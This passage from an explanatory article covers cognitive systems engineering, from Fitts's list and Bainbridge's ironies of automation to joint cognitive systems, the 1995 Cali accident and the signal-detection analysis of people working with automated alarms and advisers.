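# Joint cognitive systems and automation as a team player

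## How cognitive systems engineering arose from the study of automation

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of systems in which people and machines work together. Two psychologists, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, founded it in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over much of the routine work in power stations, chemical plants and airliners. They proposed that engineers treat operators and their equipment as a single system, called a joint cognitive system, and judge it by its overall performance. From the 2000s, Woods, the psychologist Gary Klein, the computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and several colleagues asked what a machine would need to work as a member of a team. Both lines of work responded to an older way of thinking about automation, which most engineers still learn first.

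### Function allocation and Fitts's list

Function allocation means dividing a job into tasks and giving each one to the person or the machine, whichever seems better at it. Its best-known statement comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists wrote this report on the future of American air traffic control under the direction of Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. One chapter lists, in eleven short statements, what people can do better than machines and what machines can do better than people.

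| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
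| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors admitted that the evidence for the statements was uneven. They had measurements for speed. In one set of flight experiments, pilots who had been flying blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds after seeing their instruments to begin correcting the aircraft. But they wrote that other statements were little better than informed opinion. They also sketched four possible futures for the controller, ranging from fully automatic control to human control with better displays, an early version of what engineers later called levels of automation.

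The Fitts list remained in use longer than the air traffic system it was made for. Engineers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were the most widely used technique of its kind. Function allocation is still used for groups of people and autonomous machines, although *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) also argues that it must go beyond the question of "who does what".

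### The substitution assumption

Anyone who designs by the list alone assumes that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings named this the "substitution myth" in 1997. Hollnagel, in his chapter for Sandom and Harvey's *Human Factors for Engineers* (2004), distinguished two beliefs within it: that technology can take over people's tasks without side effects, and that engineers can upgrade a machine that already does a task, again without side effects.

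Hollnagel's example of the second assumption is the antilock brake. Better brakes should reduce collisions if drivers drive as before, but drivers notice the improvement, feel safer, and drive faster or closer to the car in front. Hollnagel offers this as an illustration, without measurements, so it is more useful for explaining the assumption than for refuting it.

*The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes how Richard Cook and Woods observed anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The standard display did not let the teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so the new monitor added work that its designers had not planned. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, set the sensors to zero, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window.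 Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although technicians had to rebuild it every time.

Hollnagel and Dekker find the same belief, with far worse results, in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The upgrade was supposed to leave pilots' work unchanged, and Boeing insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no further training. Nobody told them about software that was meant to reduce the differences between the models. In two fatal accidents, this software pushed the nose down, creating an emergency for which the pilots were unprepared.

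The assumption fails because the tasks in a job depend on one another. A person who controls a process by hand also practises the skill and learns what state the process is in. If a machine takes over the controlling, the person loses that practice and information, though neither was on the list of tasks. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, concluded that refining the list could not solve this problem, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?"

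### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already worked out in detail what happens to the people who remain after automation. She wrote mainly about process control, the running of plants such as chemical works and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) defines an irony as an outcome directly opposed to the one people expected, and she traces one such outcome step by step.

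Designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient try to design them out of the system. But designers also make errors, which can become a major source of trouble in running the plant. They also cannot remove operators completely, because some tasks are too difficult to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of these tasks and may get little support for them. Their job is essentially to check that the automatic system works and, when it does not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

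An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, whereas a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has only watched an automated process for a long time may have become a beginner again by the time he has to take over. He usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than the average operator has, while he now has less. If he sets the process swinging, he will find it hard to tell the effects of the fault from the effects of his own corrections.

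The operator also has to work out what is wrong, which requires knowing how the process behaves. People learn this by acting on the process and seeing what happens, and they retain little classroom theory without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience.

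Even a well-practised expert needs to know the present state of the plant. Operators keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than a set of readings, and these take time to build up. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to act at once on an alarm does not have that time.

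Having the operator watch the process and call a supervisor when necessary is not enough, because the supervisor will be out of practice too and people cannot watch effectively for long. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks down. Making the operator keep a log does not help, since people can copy figures without taking them in. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct.

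Operators are in an even worse position when a computer makes the decisions. The computer works faster than they do and takes more into account, so they cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, yet the designers may have brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough for those decisions. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most investment in training because their operators get so little practice on the job.

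She suggested several partial remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. A plant that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut itself down. Automatic systems should fail in ways that people notice. If operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that operators can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

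Bainbridge drew on laboratory work and the experience of process plants, but she did not count how often plants fail in these ways. The experiments she cited on computer assistance also had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, while an autopilot gave better results in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Her argument is therefore that designers should plan the work that remains for people as carefully as the work they give to the machine, not that they should automate less.

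Fitts and his colleagues foresaw much of this. In the chapter that contains the list, they warned that people make poor monitors, that a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without knowing what the traffic was doing just before it, and that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead. De Winter and Dodou base part of their defence of Fitts on these passages. Hollnagel and Dekker are less fair to him, attributing to him a complaint that engineers have perfected their machines and hardly tried to improve the worker. The words come from an early nineteenth-century textbook on mechanics. Morris Viteles quoted them in his foreword to the report to illustrate an outlook that psychologists were abandoning in favour of building machines to suit people.

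De Winter and Dodou also argue that the list still broadly describes which tasks engineers automate, and that the critics, who talk of cooperation, don't explicitly tell designers whether to automate a given function. The first claim is probably right, and the second identifies a real weakness in much of the critical literature. But the list is still inadequate for designing work, because a designer can correctly predict which tasks will be automated without knowing how the remaining human job will change. In 1962, Fitts himself called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

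### From dividing the work to designing the joint system

In his 2004 chapter Hollnagel sorted the ways of dividing work into three principles:

- Under the left-over principle, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people.
- Under the compensatory principle, which is that of Fitts's list, designers compare the abilities of people and machines and give each task to the stronger party.
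- Under the complementarity principle, designers aim to keep people and machines jointly in control as conditions change, with enough overlap between them to redistribute functions when necessary.

The left-over principle produces the kind of operator Bainbridge described. Hollnagel allowed that the principle would make sense for functions that designers could automate completely, with a guarantee that the machine would never need help. Few systems come with such a guarantee. Cognitive systems engineering takes the complementarity approach instead, and it developed in settings where the lack of a guarantee had become obvious.

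The first of these places was the nuclear control room. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), traces the field to three problems of the 1970s: systems were growing more complex as computers spread, organisations were deploying the new technology badly, and the available models represented people as fairly simple information processors. His example of bad deployment is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signalled to close. The operators thought the valve was shut, and part of the reactor core melted. When Hollnagel and Woods wrote their founding paper a few years later, Hollnagel was at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and Woods was at Westinghouse, an American reactor builder.

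Research then turned to the airliner's flight deck, where Woods and Sarter studied how pilots worked with the flight management system, the on-board computer that holds the flight plan. Pilots enter the route, heights and speeds. The computer works out the path and can then steer the aircraft along it through the autopilot and automatic throttle. It has many modes and can switch between them without a new command when the aircraft reaches a certain height or point on the route. A pilot who misses the switch may meet an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. According to Hollnagel's chapter in Sandom and Harvey, baffled users of such machines ask what the machine is doing now, what will happen next, and why it did what it did.

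People ask the same questions about a poor colleague, and around 2000 this comparison became a research programme. Klein had studied how firefighters and other experienced people make decisions under time pressure. Bradshaw designed software agents at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, where Paul Feltovich and Robert Hoffman also worked. The four of them and Woods took what researchers knew about how people coordinate and asked how much of it a machine could do. In their 2004 paper, an "agent" is a program or robot that can carry out a task with some independence, so the people around it have to fit their actions to what it does.

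The main works of this line appeared over some twenty years:

- **1983:** Hollnagel and Woods, "Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles", the founding paper.
- **1985:** Woods, "Cognitive Technologies", an article on how a person and an advising computer reach decisions together.
- **2002:** Klaus Christoffersen and Woods, "How to Make Automated Systems Team Players", a chapter on what people need to see of a machine's activity and how they can redirect it.
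- **2004:** Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich, "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'", a short paper that lists what a machine would have to do to work in a team.
- **2005:** Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods, "Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity", a chapter that gives the theory behind the ten challenges.
- **2005 and 2006:** Hollnagel and Woods's two books called *Joint Cognitive Systems*, the first on the foundations of the field and the second on the patterns that its studies had found in people's work.

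## What a joint cognitive system is and where its boundary lies

A joint cognitive system consists of two or more systems that an analyst considers together, at least one of which is itself a cognitive system. Hollnagel and Woods defined "cognitive system" one way in their founding paper of 1983 and another way in their 2005 book. The later definition makes it much easier to count a crew or a whole organisation as a cognitive system.

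### From inner processes to control

In 1983 Hollnagel and Woods described a cognitive system largely by what goes on inside it. *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, an essay on the aims of the field, reproduces the passage. Such a system pursues goals, manipulates symbols and uses general knowledge of the world for guidance. It can look at a problem in more than one way, and it uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. People obviously fit this description, and Hollnagel and Woods thought that machines were "potentially if not actually" cognitive and that a man-machine system, regarded as a whole, was "definitely a cognitive system".

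The new and important claim was that the whole is a cognitive system, but the definition made this hard to defend. A pilot has knowledge of herself and makes plans, but it is much less clear where a pilot and an autopilot together keep their knowledge of themselves, or which symbols they manipulate. If the pilot supplies all this, then the pilot is the cognitive system and the autopilot is only equipment.

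The 2005 definition avoids the difficulty by leaving out symbols, self-knowledge and plans. *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of Hollnagel and Woods's two books, quotes the definition, in which a cognitive system "can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder. A ship without a helmsman drifts and an uncooled reactor overheats, and "anti-entropic" refers to the work somebody or something must do to keep them in the desired state. Hollnagel wrote more plainly, on a Linköping University web page about the field, that a cognitive system can control what it does.

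An observer can judge control from the outside. If a crew brings its ship back on course after a gust of wind and handles the next gust better, the crew and ship together meet the definition. The observer doesn't have to locate the ship's knowledge of itself. A hospital that rearranges its staff after a bad winter also meets the definition. Hollnagel's list of such systems includes people, higher animals, organisations and certain kinds of machines.

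The field's name does not reflect this change. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* cites Hollnagel's remark that "cognitive systems engineering" can be read either as systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or as the engineering of cognitive systems. He and Woods meant the second. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) adds that their constant use of "cognitive" suggests a theory about mental processing, though they apparently did not intend to give that impression.

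In the fullest account, Sanderson's *Understanding cognitive work* (2017), a joint cognitive system is a cognitive system combined with another cognitive system, a physical object, or a rule that people use in the work. A person with a tool is therefore a joint cognitive system, as are two people working together, but a person alone is only a cognitive system, as Baxter notes. Hollnagel and Woods called the relation between the parts "co-agency" rather than interaction, because they were interested in what the parts bring about together. They thought it useful to describe a joint system as if it had a purpose, usually that of the people in it, and left aside whether the machine part has goals.

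Hollnagel and Woods distinguished two relations between a person and a tool, borrowing from the philosopher Don Ihde. In an embodiment relation, the tool amplifies what the person can do, and the person deals with the world through it. In a hermeneutic relation, the tool interprets the world for the person, who ends up dealing with the tool's picture of it. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to aim for embodiment, and warned that people are more likely to depend on a computer as an interpreter as it grows more sophisticated. The operators at Three Mile Island faced a simple form of this danger when they saw the panel light clearly but were wrong about the valve. But nobody can run a reactor without instruments that interpret it, so designers can only choose how much the instruments interpret.

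### How a joint system stays in control

Hollnagel and Lind describe control in terms of a process, a controller and an environment. The controller can observe the process's outputs and change some of its inputs. The environment supplies the other inputs, called disturbances. The controller must adjust the inputs it can change so that the whole meets a goal despite the disturbances.

A pilot's descent can illustrate feedback and feedforward control. Suppose a pilot has to descend 6,000 feet over the next 20 nautical miles. At 4 miles a minute this will take five minutes, so the aircraft should descend at 1,200 feet a minute. But an unnoticed tailwind is carrying the aircraft at 5 miles a minute. After 10 miles, two minutes have passed and the aircraft has lost 2,400 feet instead of 3,000. The pilot sees the difference and corrects it by descending the remaining 3,600 feet in two minutes,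 at 1,800 feet a minute. This is feedback control, which corrects a difference after it has appeared. A pilot who knew about the wind would have descended at 1,500 feet a minute from the start, using feedforward control, which acts on a prediction before any difference has appeared.

Feedback needs no prediction, but it always corrects errors after they occur. If the process changes faster than the corrections, they can make the errors larger, as when Bainbridge's beginner makes the plant oscillate. Feedforward allows earlier action but fails when the prediction is wrong. Most skilled work combines the two. People's expectations direct what they look for, and what they find changes their expectations, so Hollnagel and Woods describe people as searching for information rather than responding to whatever a display shows.

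Feedforward also requires a good model of the thing to be controlled. Hollnagel and Woods therefore took the unfashionable view that adaptive interfaces, which change to suit the user, could be expected to work only in narrow and well-understood jobs. People adapt well to one another because each is, in effect, a model of the other, but machines were poor models of their users. This view depends on how well a machine can model a person, and Hollnagel and Woods were judging the machines of 2005.

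How far ahead a system can look depends on its circumstances. Hollnagel's contextual control model, which the book sets out, describes four control modes:

| Control mode | How the system chooses its next action | Time it seems to have |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | More or less at random, as in a panic | Far too little |
| Opportunistic | By whatever stands out at the moment | Barely enough, or too little |
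| Tactical | By a known procedure or a short plan | Limited but enough |
| Strategic | By longer-term goals and the later effects of acting now | Plenty |

These modes are points on a continuous scale, and a system moves along it as time runs short, goals multiply or actions fail. The effect of time depends on how much people think they have, so a crew that wrongly believes it must hurry will lose control in much the same way as one that really must. The modes also help in thinking about equipment, since a display that shows a problem five minutes earlier may keep a crew in the tactical mode. But they are descriptions, and an analyst who assigns a crew to one is making a judgment about its behaviour.

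### What belongs inside the boundary

Hollnagel and Woods proposed a practical test for drawing the boundary. The analyst asks whether a thing matters to the system's ability to stay in control, and whether the system can effectively control that thing. If both are true, the thing is part of the system. If it matters but the system cannot control it, like the weather for an aircraft, it is part of the environment. If the system can control it but it doesn't matter, the analyst may include it or leave it out. The analyst can ignore anything that meets neither condition.

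Baxter points out that the boundary of a joint cognitive system depends on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis. For example, an aircraft's catering matters little to a study of landings but a great deal to a study of how long aircraft stand at the gate.

The definitions also imply that joint cognitive systems can nest inside one another. A pilot and a flight computer that keep an aircraft on its path are in control of what they do, so together they are a cognitive system. They can therefore be part of a larger joint system, which can itself be part of a still larger one. Something in the environment of the smaller system may be part of the larger one.

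### One accident at three sizes

On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami struck a mountain at night while approaching Cali, Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. The Colombian investigators' findings support different explanations of the crash depending on where one draws the boundary of the joint cognitive system.

The smallest boundary contains the captain and the flight management system. The captain wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart marked with the letter R. He entered R, but in the computer's database that letter stood for another beacon, Romeo, more than 100 miles away near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left towards Romeo. On this account, the accident began with a mismatch between the chart and the database. Preventing another would mean making the two agree, or having the computer show clearly where a new course leads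 before the aircraft follows it.

If the boundary includes both pilots and the whole aircraft, the wrong letter explains only part of what happened. The first officer was flying while the captain worked the computer and the radio. They had accepted a shorter approach than planned, so they had to descend quickly and had extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that increase drag. Neither pilot checked the new course before the aircraft took it, and they kept descending while they tried to work out where they were. When the ground warning sounded, they applied power and pulled up but left the speedbrakes out. With this boundary, the explanation is that the crew ran short of time and did not break off the approach. The obvious remedies are joint checks of every course change, a rule about climbing when lost, and speedbrakes that retract when the pilots apply full power.

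If the system includes air traffic control, the analysis can also explain the crew's hurry, which came from the controller's offer of a shorter approach. The captain took a clearance from the controller to mean that he could fly directly to Cali. When he entered this in the computer, the points along the way vanished from the display, including the one where the controller wanted a report. The controller had no radar, so he could not see the aircraft leave its route. He later told investigators that some of the crew's requests had made little sense to him, but that his English was not good enough to question them. With the boundary drawn here, the remedies would include radar and a better command of a common language.

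All three explanations are true, and a safety board should want them all. In Hollnagel's terms, the crew moved from a tactical mode, with a planned approach, into an opportunistic one. An analyst who draws the smallest boundary cannot see this shift. The pressures that produced it are visible within the largest boundary, though an analyst who looked only at that level might never discover the role of the letter R.

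The test also explains why the controller can be inside or outside the boundary, depending on the system's purpose. The crew needed him but could not control what he did, so when the system is the crew and aircraft, he is part of its environment. If the purpose is to bring all the traffic safely into Cali, he is part of the system because he is one of the people doing that work. The mountains are part of the environment in both cases, and would be however widely the boundary was drawn.

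New ways of working can also move the boundary. *Flight decks and free flight* examines the change from managed flight, in which controllers direct the traffic, to free flight, in which crews choose more of their own routes. It concludes that free flight would change the structure of the work as well as add to the pilots' tasks, because the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control would both change considerably. Analysts can limit a system in time too. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* follows information around a flight deck during one phase of a flight. The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA, uses this vocabulary in its published guidance on "joint cognitive human machine systems", which has an appendix on Woods and Hollnagel's concepts.

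Control also passes between members inside the boundary, for example when a pilot hands the flying to the autopilot. Lundberg, who has developed a framework for studying these changes in control, places them at the "joints" of the human-machine system, where the members communicate or otherwise interact, as the captain and the computer did at Cali through a single keystroke.

### Distributed cognition and human-computer interaction

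Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, set out in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), also takes the whole group and its equipment as the unit of study. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* compares this theory with that of joint cognitive systems. Hutchins observed navigation aboard the USS Palau, an American naval ship. The work required ten people as well as instruments and charts, and none of them alone determined the ship's progress. Hutchins concluded that the computation was spread across the people, their equipment and their surroundings, and across time, since what one person does now can shape what another does later.

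Hutchins studies how such a group computes, while Hollnagel and Woods study how it stays in control. On the bridge of a ship, Hutchins would follow a bearing as it becomes an entry in a log and then a line on a chart. Hollnagel and Woods would ask whether the crew and ship keep to a safe course, what disturbs them and how they recover, and much of that can be answered without tracing the calculations. The theories complement each other because an analyst who finds that a crew has lost control will often need Hutchins's method to find where the information went wrong.

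People still confuse the boundary of a joint cognitive system with the boundary of the user's self. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, cite "classic theories of joint cognitive systems" for the view that cognition is distributed across agents and artefacts, and argue that engineers should model AI as part of the user's self. Hollnagel and Woods offer little support for that proposal. They treated people and machines as one system to describe what the two do together, without denying that they are physically separate. An analyst can therefore put a pilot and a flight computer inside one boundary without making any claim about where the pilot's self ends.

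Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, looks at many of the same people and machines as the study of joint cognitive systems. Hollnagel says the difference is in the approach, since he cares more about the performance of the whole than about the exchanges between the parts. The two approaches can lead to different judgments of the same design. Someone who studies the exchanges may welcome a screen with a few clear choices because users make fewer mistakes with it. Hollnagel and Woods complained that such a screen forces people to behave like automata. It makes the system easier to use in the situations its designer expected, but makes it difficult or impossible for people to find another way of working when something else happens.

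### Three objections

Critics can fairly complain that analysts draw the boundary wherever it suits them. *Work with technology*, a chapter in a 1995 book that Hollnagel co-edited, comes close to admitting this. It says that how much to include is "entirely pragmatic and should not worry us", and that the boundary may stop at the walls of the control room or take in management, training and software design. The 2005 test improves on this because two analysts who agree on a system's purpose can use it to settle what belongs to the system. They may still disagree on the purpose, which matters because the boundary affects what they find. A manufacturer that draws the boundary around the cockpit will tend to find pilot errors, whereas an analyst who includes the manufacturer may find that nobody told the pilots about the software, as with the 737 MAX. The best protection is to state the purpose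 openly and repeat the analysis with a wider boundary, as in the Cali example.

Another complaint is that the definition is too broad. It includes a person cutting paper with scissors and, if rules count as artefacts, a clerk with a list of office rules. One reply, found in Baxter's account of the field, is that in practice researchers study joint systems with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or the process runs at a pace the user does not set. Ordinary scissors have none of these features, and a flight management system has all three. The features are a good guide to what is worth studying, but relying on them implies that the definition alone does not identify the interesting cases, and that calling a machine "cognitive" credited it with less in 2005 than in 1983.

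Norros and Salo (2009), in *Design of joint systems*, object that the approach concentrates on the relation between people and technology and leaves out the environment. They argue that designers have moved from single products to intelligent environments, and that the joint system should include the surroundings in which people pursue their activity. They call this wider system a "joint intelligent system" and describe it by its habits, a term from semiotics, the study of signs. A habit is a general pattern that recurs in what the system does in particular situations, and identifying it lets the analyst express what the system's functioning is for.

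Woods was already working in 1988 with a "cognitive systems triad" of agents, artefacts and the external world, so it is too strong to say that the environment was left out. Sanderson explains that an analyst cannot study the three separately and then add up the results, which is why researchers in the tradition want qualified people dealing with realistic problems using representative tools. The account of control also needs an environment, since without disturbances there would be nothing to control. The remaining dispute is whether the surroundings are part of the system or something it has to cope with. Hollnagel and Woods have the better argument for an aircraft in a storm, because the crew cannot command the storm. Norros and Salo have a stronger case in a building full of sensors and automatic equipment, where the surroundings are themselves a machine. Yet the boundary test would already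 count as part of the system anything in that building that matters to the occupants' work and responds to their control.

### Xu's framework for people and AI

Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, applies the idea to current AI. In his "human-AI joint cognitive system", a person and an AI system, which may consist of several AI agents, work together as two cognitive agents. Each can take the initiative. The person follows what the AI is doing, and the AI monitors the person's intentions and physical and emotional state. Xu's examples include a driver who shares the driving with an AI, and a large airliner with one human pilot and an AI co-pilot.

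He also treats joint cognitive systems as nested, and he names the larger ones. Several human-AI systems that depend on one another form a "joint cognitive ecosystem", such as the drivers, cars, traffic systems and command centres of a city. This ecosystem is part of an "intelligent sociotechnical system", which also includes organisations, culture and job design. A city's traffic safety depends on coordination across all the cars, drivers and control centres, so improving each car separately will not ensure it.

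But unlike Hollnagel and Woods, Xu describes both agents with Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which an operator perceives the current situation, understands it and predicts what will happen next. He assumes the machine has a similar mechanism. This brings back the inner processing that the 2005 definition left out, and it lets a designer ask which of the three steps the AI performs badly. However, a machine may control a process well without going through those steps, and the framework would then describe it wrongly.

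Xu also insists that people lead the work and make the final decision. The 2005 definition has no such rule, because a joint system can be in control whichever member makes the final decision. Xu adds the rule because he takes seriously computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's warning that describing AI as a teammate could lead designers to give away human control. The rule is reasonable, but people need more than formal authority to follow it. The single pilot in Xu's airliner can overrule the AI only if he can judge its proposals in the time available. Bainbridge's operators had to approve the decisions of a faster computer and could not judge them in time.

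## How well a person and an advising machine decide together

Two years after Bainbridge described operators who had to approve a computer's decisions, Woods examined the same problem in programs that give advice in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). Researchers were then building expert systems, which applied specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosing an infection. Woods asked what kind of joint cognitive system a person and such a program would form, and whether it would decide better than either alone.

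### The hypothetical consultant

Woods imagined a typical session with a computer consultant. The user starts the program, which prompts for the facts it needs. The user finds and enters them, and the program returns a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually justifies the answer, and then accepts or overrides the answer.

Designers who concentrate on making an advising machine expert leave the user whatever the machine can't do. The user gathers data for it and later filters out its bad answers. This is Hollnagel's left-over principle applied to decisions. Woods complained that designers were using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment instead of designing an interface for the human.

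When doctors ignored a program's advice, designers tended to see the doctors as the problem. In 1983 two designers suggested letting physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use those facts. Woods thought such resistance was very often a symptom of a badly designed partnership.

Filtering the possible diagnoses is the harder job. The programs commonly attached a confidence number to each one. These numbers usually only ranked the diagnoses by likelihood, but the screen presented them as if the size of the differences between them was also meaningful. The user still had to decide whether to act on the most likely diagnosis or on a less likely one that would be more dangerous to miss.

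Users are responsible for the outcome and in principle have the authority to overrule the machine, but in practice they can only accept or reject its answer. Suppose a hospital will blame a doctor severely for wrongly overruling the program, but hardly at all for wrongly following it. The doctor will soon stop overruling it, whatever the patient's condition. Another doctor may escape the dilemma by finding reasons to distrust the program and rejecting everything it recommends. Woods called this situation the responsibility/authority double bind, and cited earlier reports of it among users of simpler decision aids and in an automated steel mill. Doctors who refer a patient to a human specialist avoid it because they generally hand over the responsibility and the authority together.

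Users also need expertise to recognise a bad answer, and they may lose it if the program does the diagnosing, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their manual skill. Good explanations might help users keep their expertise. But Woods had met commercial developers who worried that explanations would help competitors copy the system, or would train employees who could leave and compete with the company.

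A cautious user can work out an answer independently and compare it with the machine's. Woods called this arrangement redundant, because the person and the machine do the same job, and contrasted it with a diverse one, in which each contributes something different. Redundancy may help when people are inconsistent or forgetful, but it helps less when the machine gets stuck. Woods quoted a complaint that programs for laying out integrated circuits would do nearly the whole job, then leave five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer didn't know why the program had put anything where it had, so he had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

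Builders of expert systems counted a program as a success if its answers were usually correct. Woods wanted them to judge the person and machine together, and thought the pair's performance should be "greater than the possible performance of either element alone". He expected the hypothetical consultant to fail this test, and thought the pair might do worse than the machine alone.

Woods's alternative came partly from research on human advisers. In 1980 Alty and Coombs studied the people who advised computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem that only resembled the user's. In the better meetings, the two worked out together what the problem was. Woods therefore favoured programs that criticise a plan the user has made, for example by warning of a side effect or a missing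 precondition. The user keeps control, and the machine can contribute even if the user knows more about most of the problem.

### Two decision makers in series

Woods argued against the consultant mainly on grounds of design. The mathematics came from his work with Robert Sorkin, a psychologist who studied how people detect faint signals. Their paper *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) models an automatic monitor that watches a process and alerts a person, who then examines the evidence and confirms or dismisses the alarm.

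Signal detection theory describes any decision maker that has to tell a signal, such as a fault, from noise. It separately measures sensitivity, which is how well the decision maker can tell faults from normal conditions, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence the decision maker requires before reporting a fault. Lowering the criterion catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together, which makes the theory well suited to Woods's standard.

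The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An alarm that sounds for 95% of faults and 5% of normal cases has a d′ of 1.64 + 1.64, or about 3.3. If its designer makes the criterion stricter, so that it sounds for only 80% of faults, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.7%. The d′ is then 0.84 + 2.45, again about 3.3. The alarm is exactly as good at telling faults from normal conditions as before.

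The two settings nevertheless give the person very different work. As an illustration, take 10,000 cases of which 100 are faults:

| | Lenient criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that set off the alarm | 95 | 80 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 71 |
| Total alarms | 590 | about 151 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 53% |

With the lenient setting, five out of six alarms are false, even though the system classifies 95% of all cases correctly. Normal cases are so common that 5% of them far outnumber the faults. Someone who has answered a few dozen of these alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false. With the strict setting, slightly more than half of the alarms indicate a fault, but the system misses four times as many faults.

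The better setting depends on how much time the person has, which a designer would not discover by testing the alarm by itself. Suppose that on checking an alarm the person recognises 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. If the person has time to check every alarm, the pair catches about 86 faults with the lenient setting and 72 with the strict one, but the lenient setting also leads to about 50 needless interventions instead of 7. If the person can check only 150 alarms, chosen at random, the pair catches about 22 faults with the lenient setting and still about 72 with the strict one.

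Sorkin and Woods reached the same conclusion in general form. Designers usually choose the criterion that best balances hits and false alarms for the monitor alone, which is not the best setting for the pair. Their model also allows the person and the monitor to share some noise. The illustration leaves this out, so it overstates how well the pair performs, because a person and a monitor that rely on the same broken sensor will tend to be wrong together.

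Robinson and Sorkin, also in 1985, worked out how the person should respond. In their contingent criterion model, the person uses one criterion after an alarm and another when the alarm is silent. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the rule for the case where both kinds of error are equally serious. If p is the probability of a fault given whether the alarm has sounded, the person should report a fault only when the other evidence favours one by a ratio of at least (1 − p)/p. After a lenient alarm in the example, this ratio is about 5, so the person should have fairly strong evidence before acting. After a strict alarm it is about 0.9, so evidence that points neither way is enough. When the alarm is silent, the ratio is in the hundreds or more, so a person who follows the rule will nearly always leave the process alone and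 will miss most of the faults the alarm missed.

People adjust their judgments in the right direction when a machine advises them, but too little. In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 adults to judge whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, and told them that an automatic aid was right 93% of the time. Without the aid, participants correctly identified 82 or 83% of the orange images and called 13 or 14% of the blue ones orange. With it, those figures were about 90% and 10%, but participants would have done better by copying the aid every time. In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for how strong its evidence was, which made no detectable difference.

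### The 2024 meta-analysis

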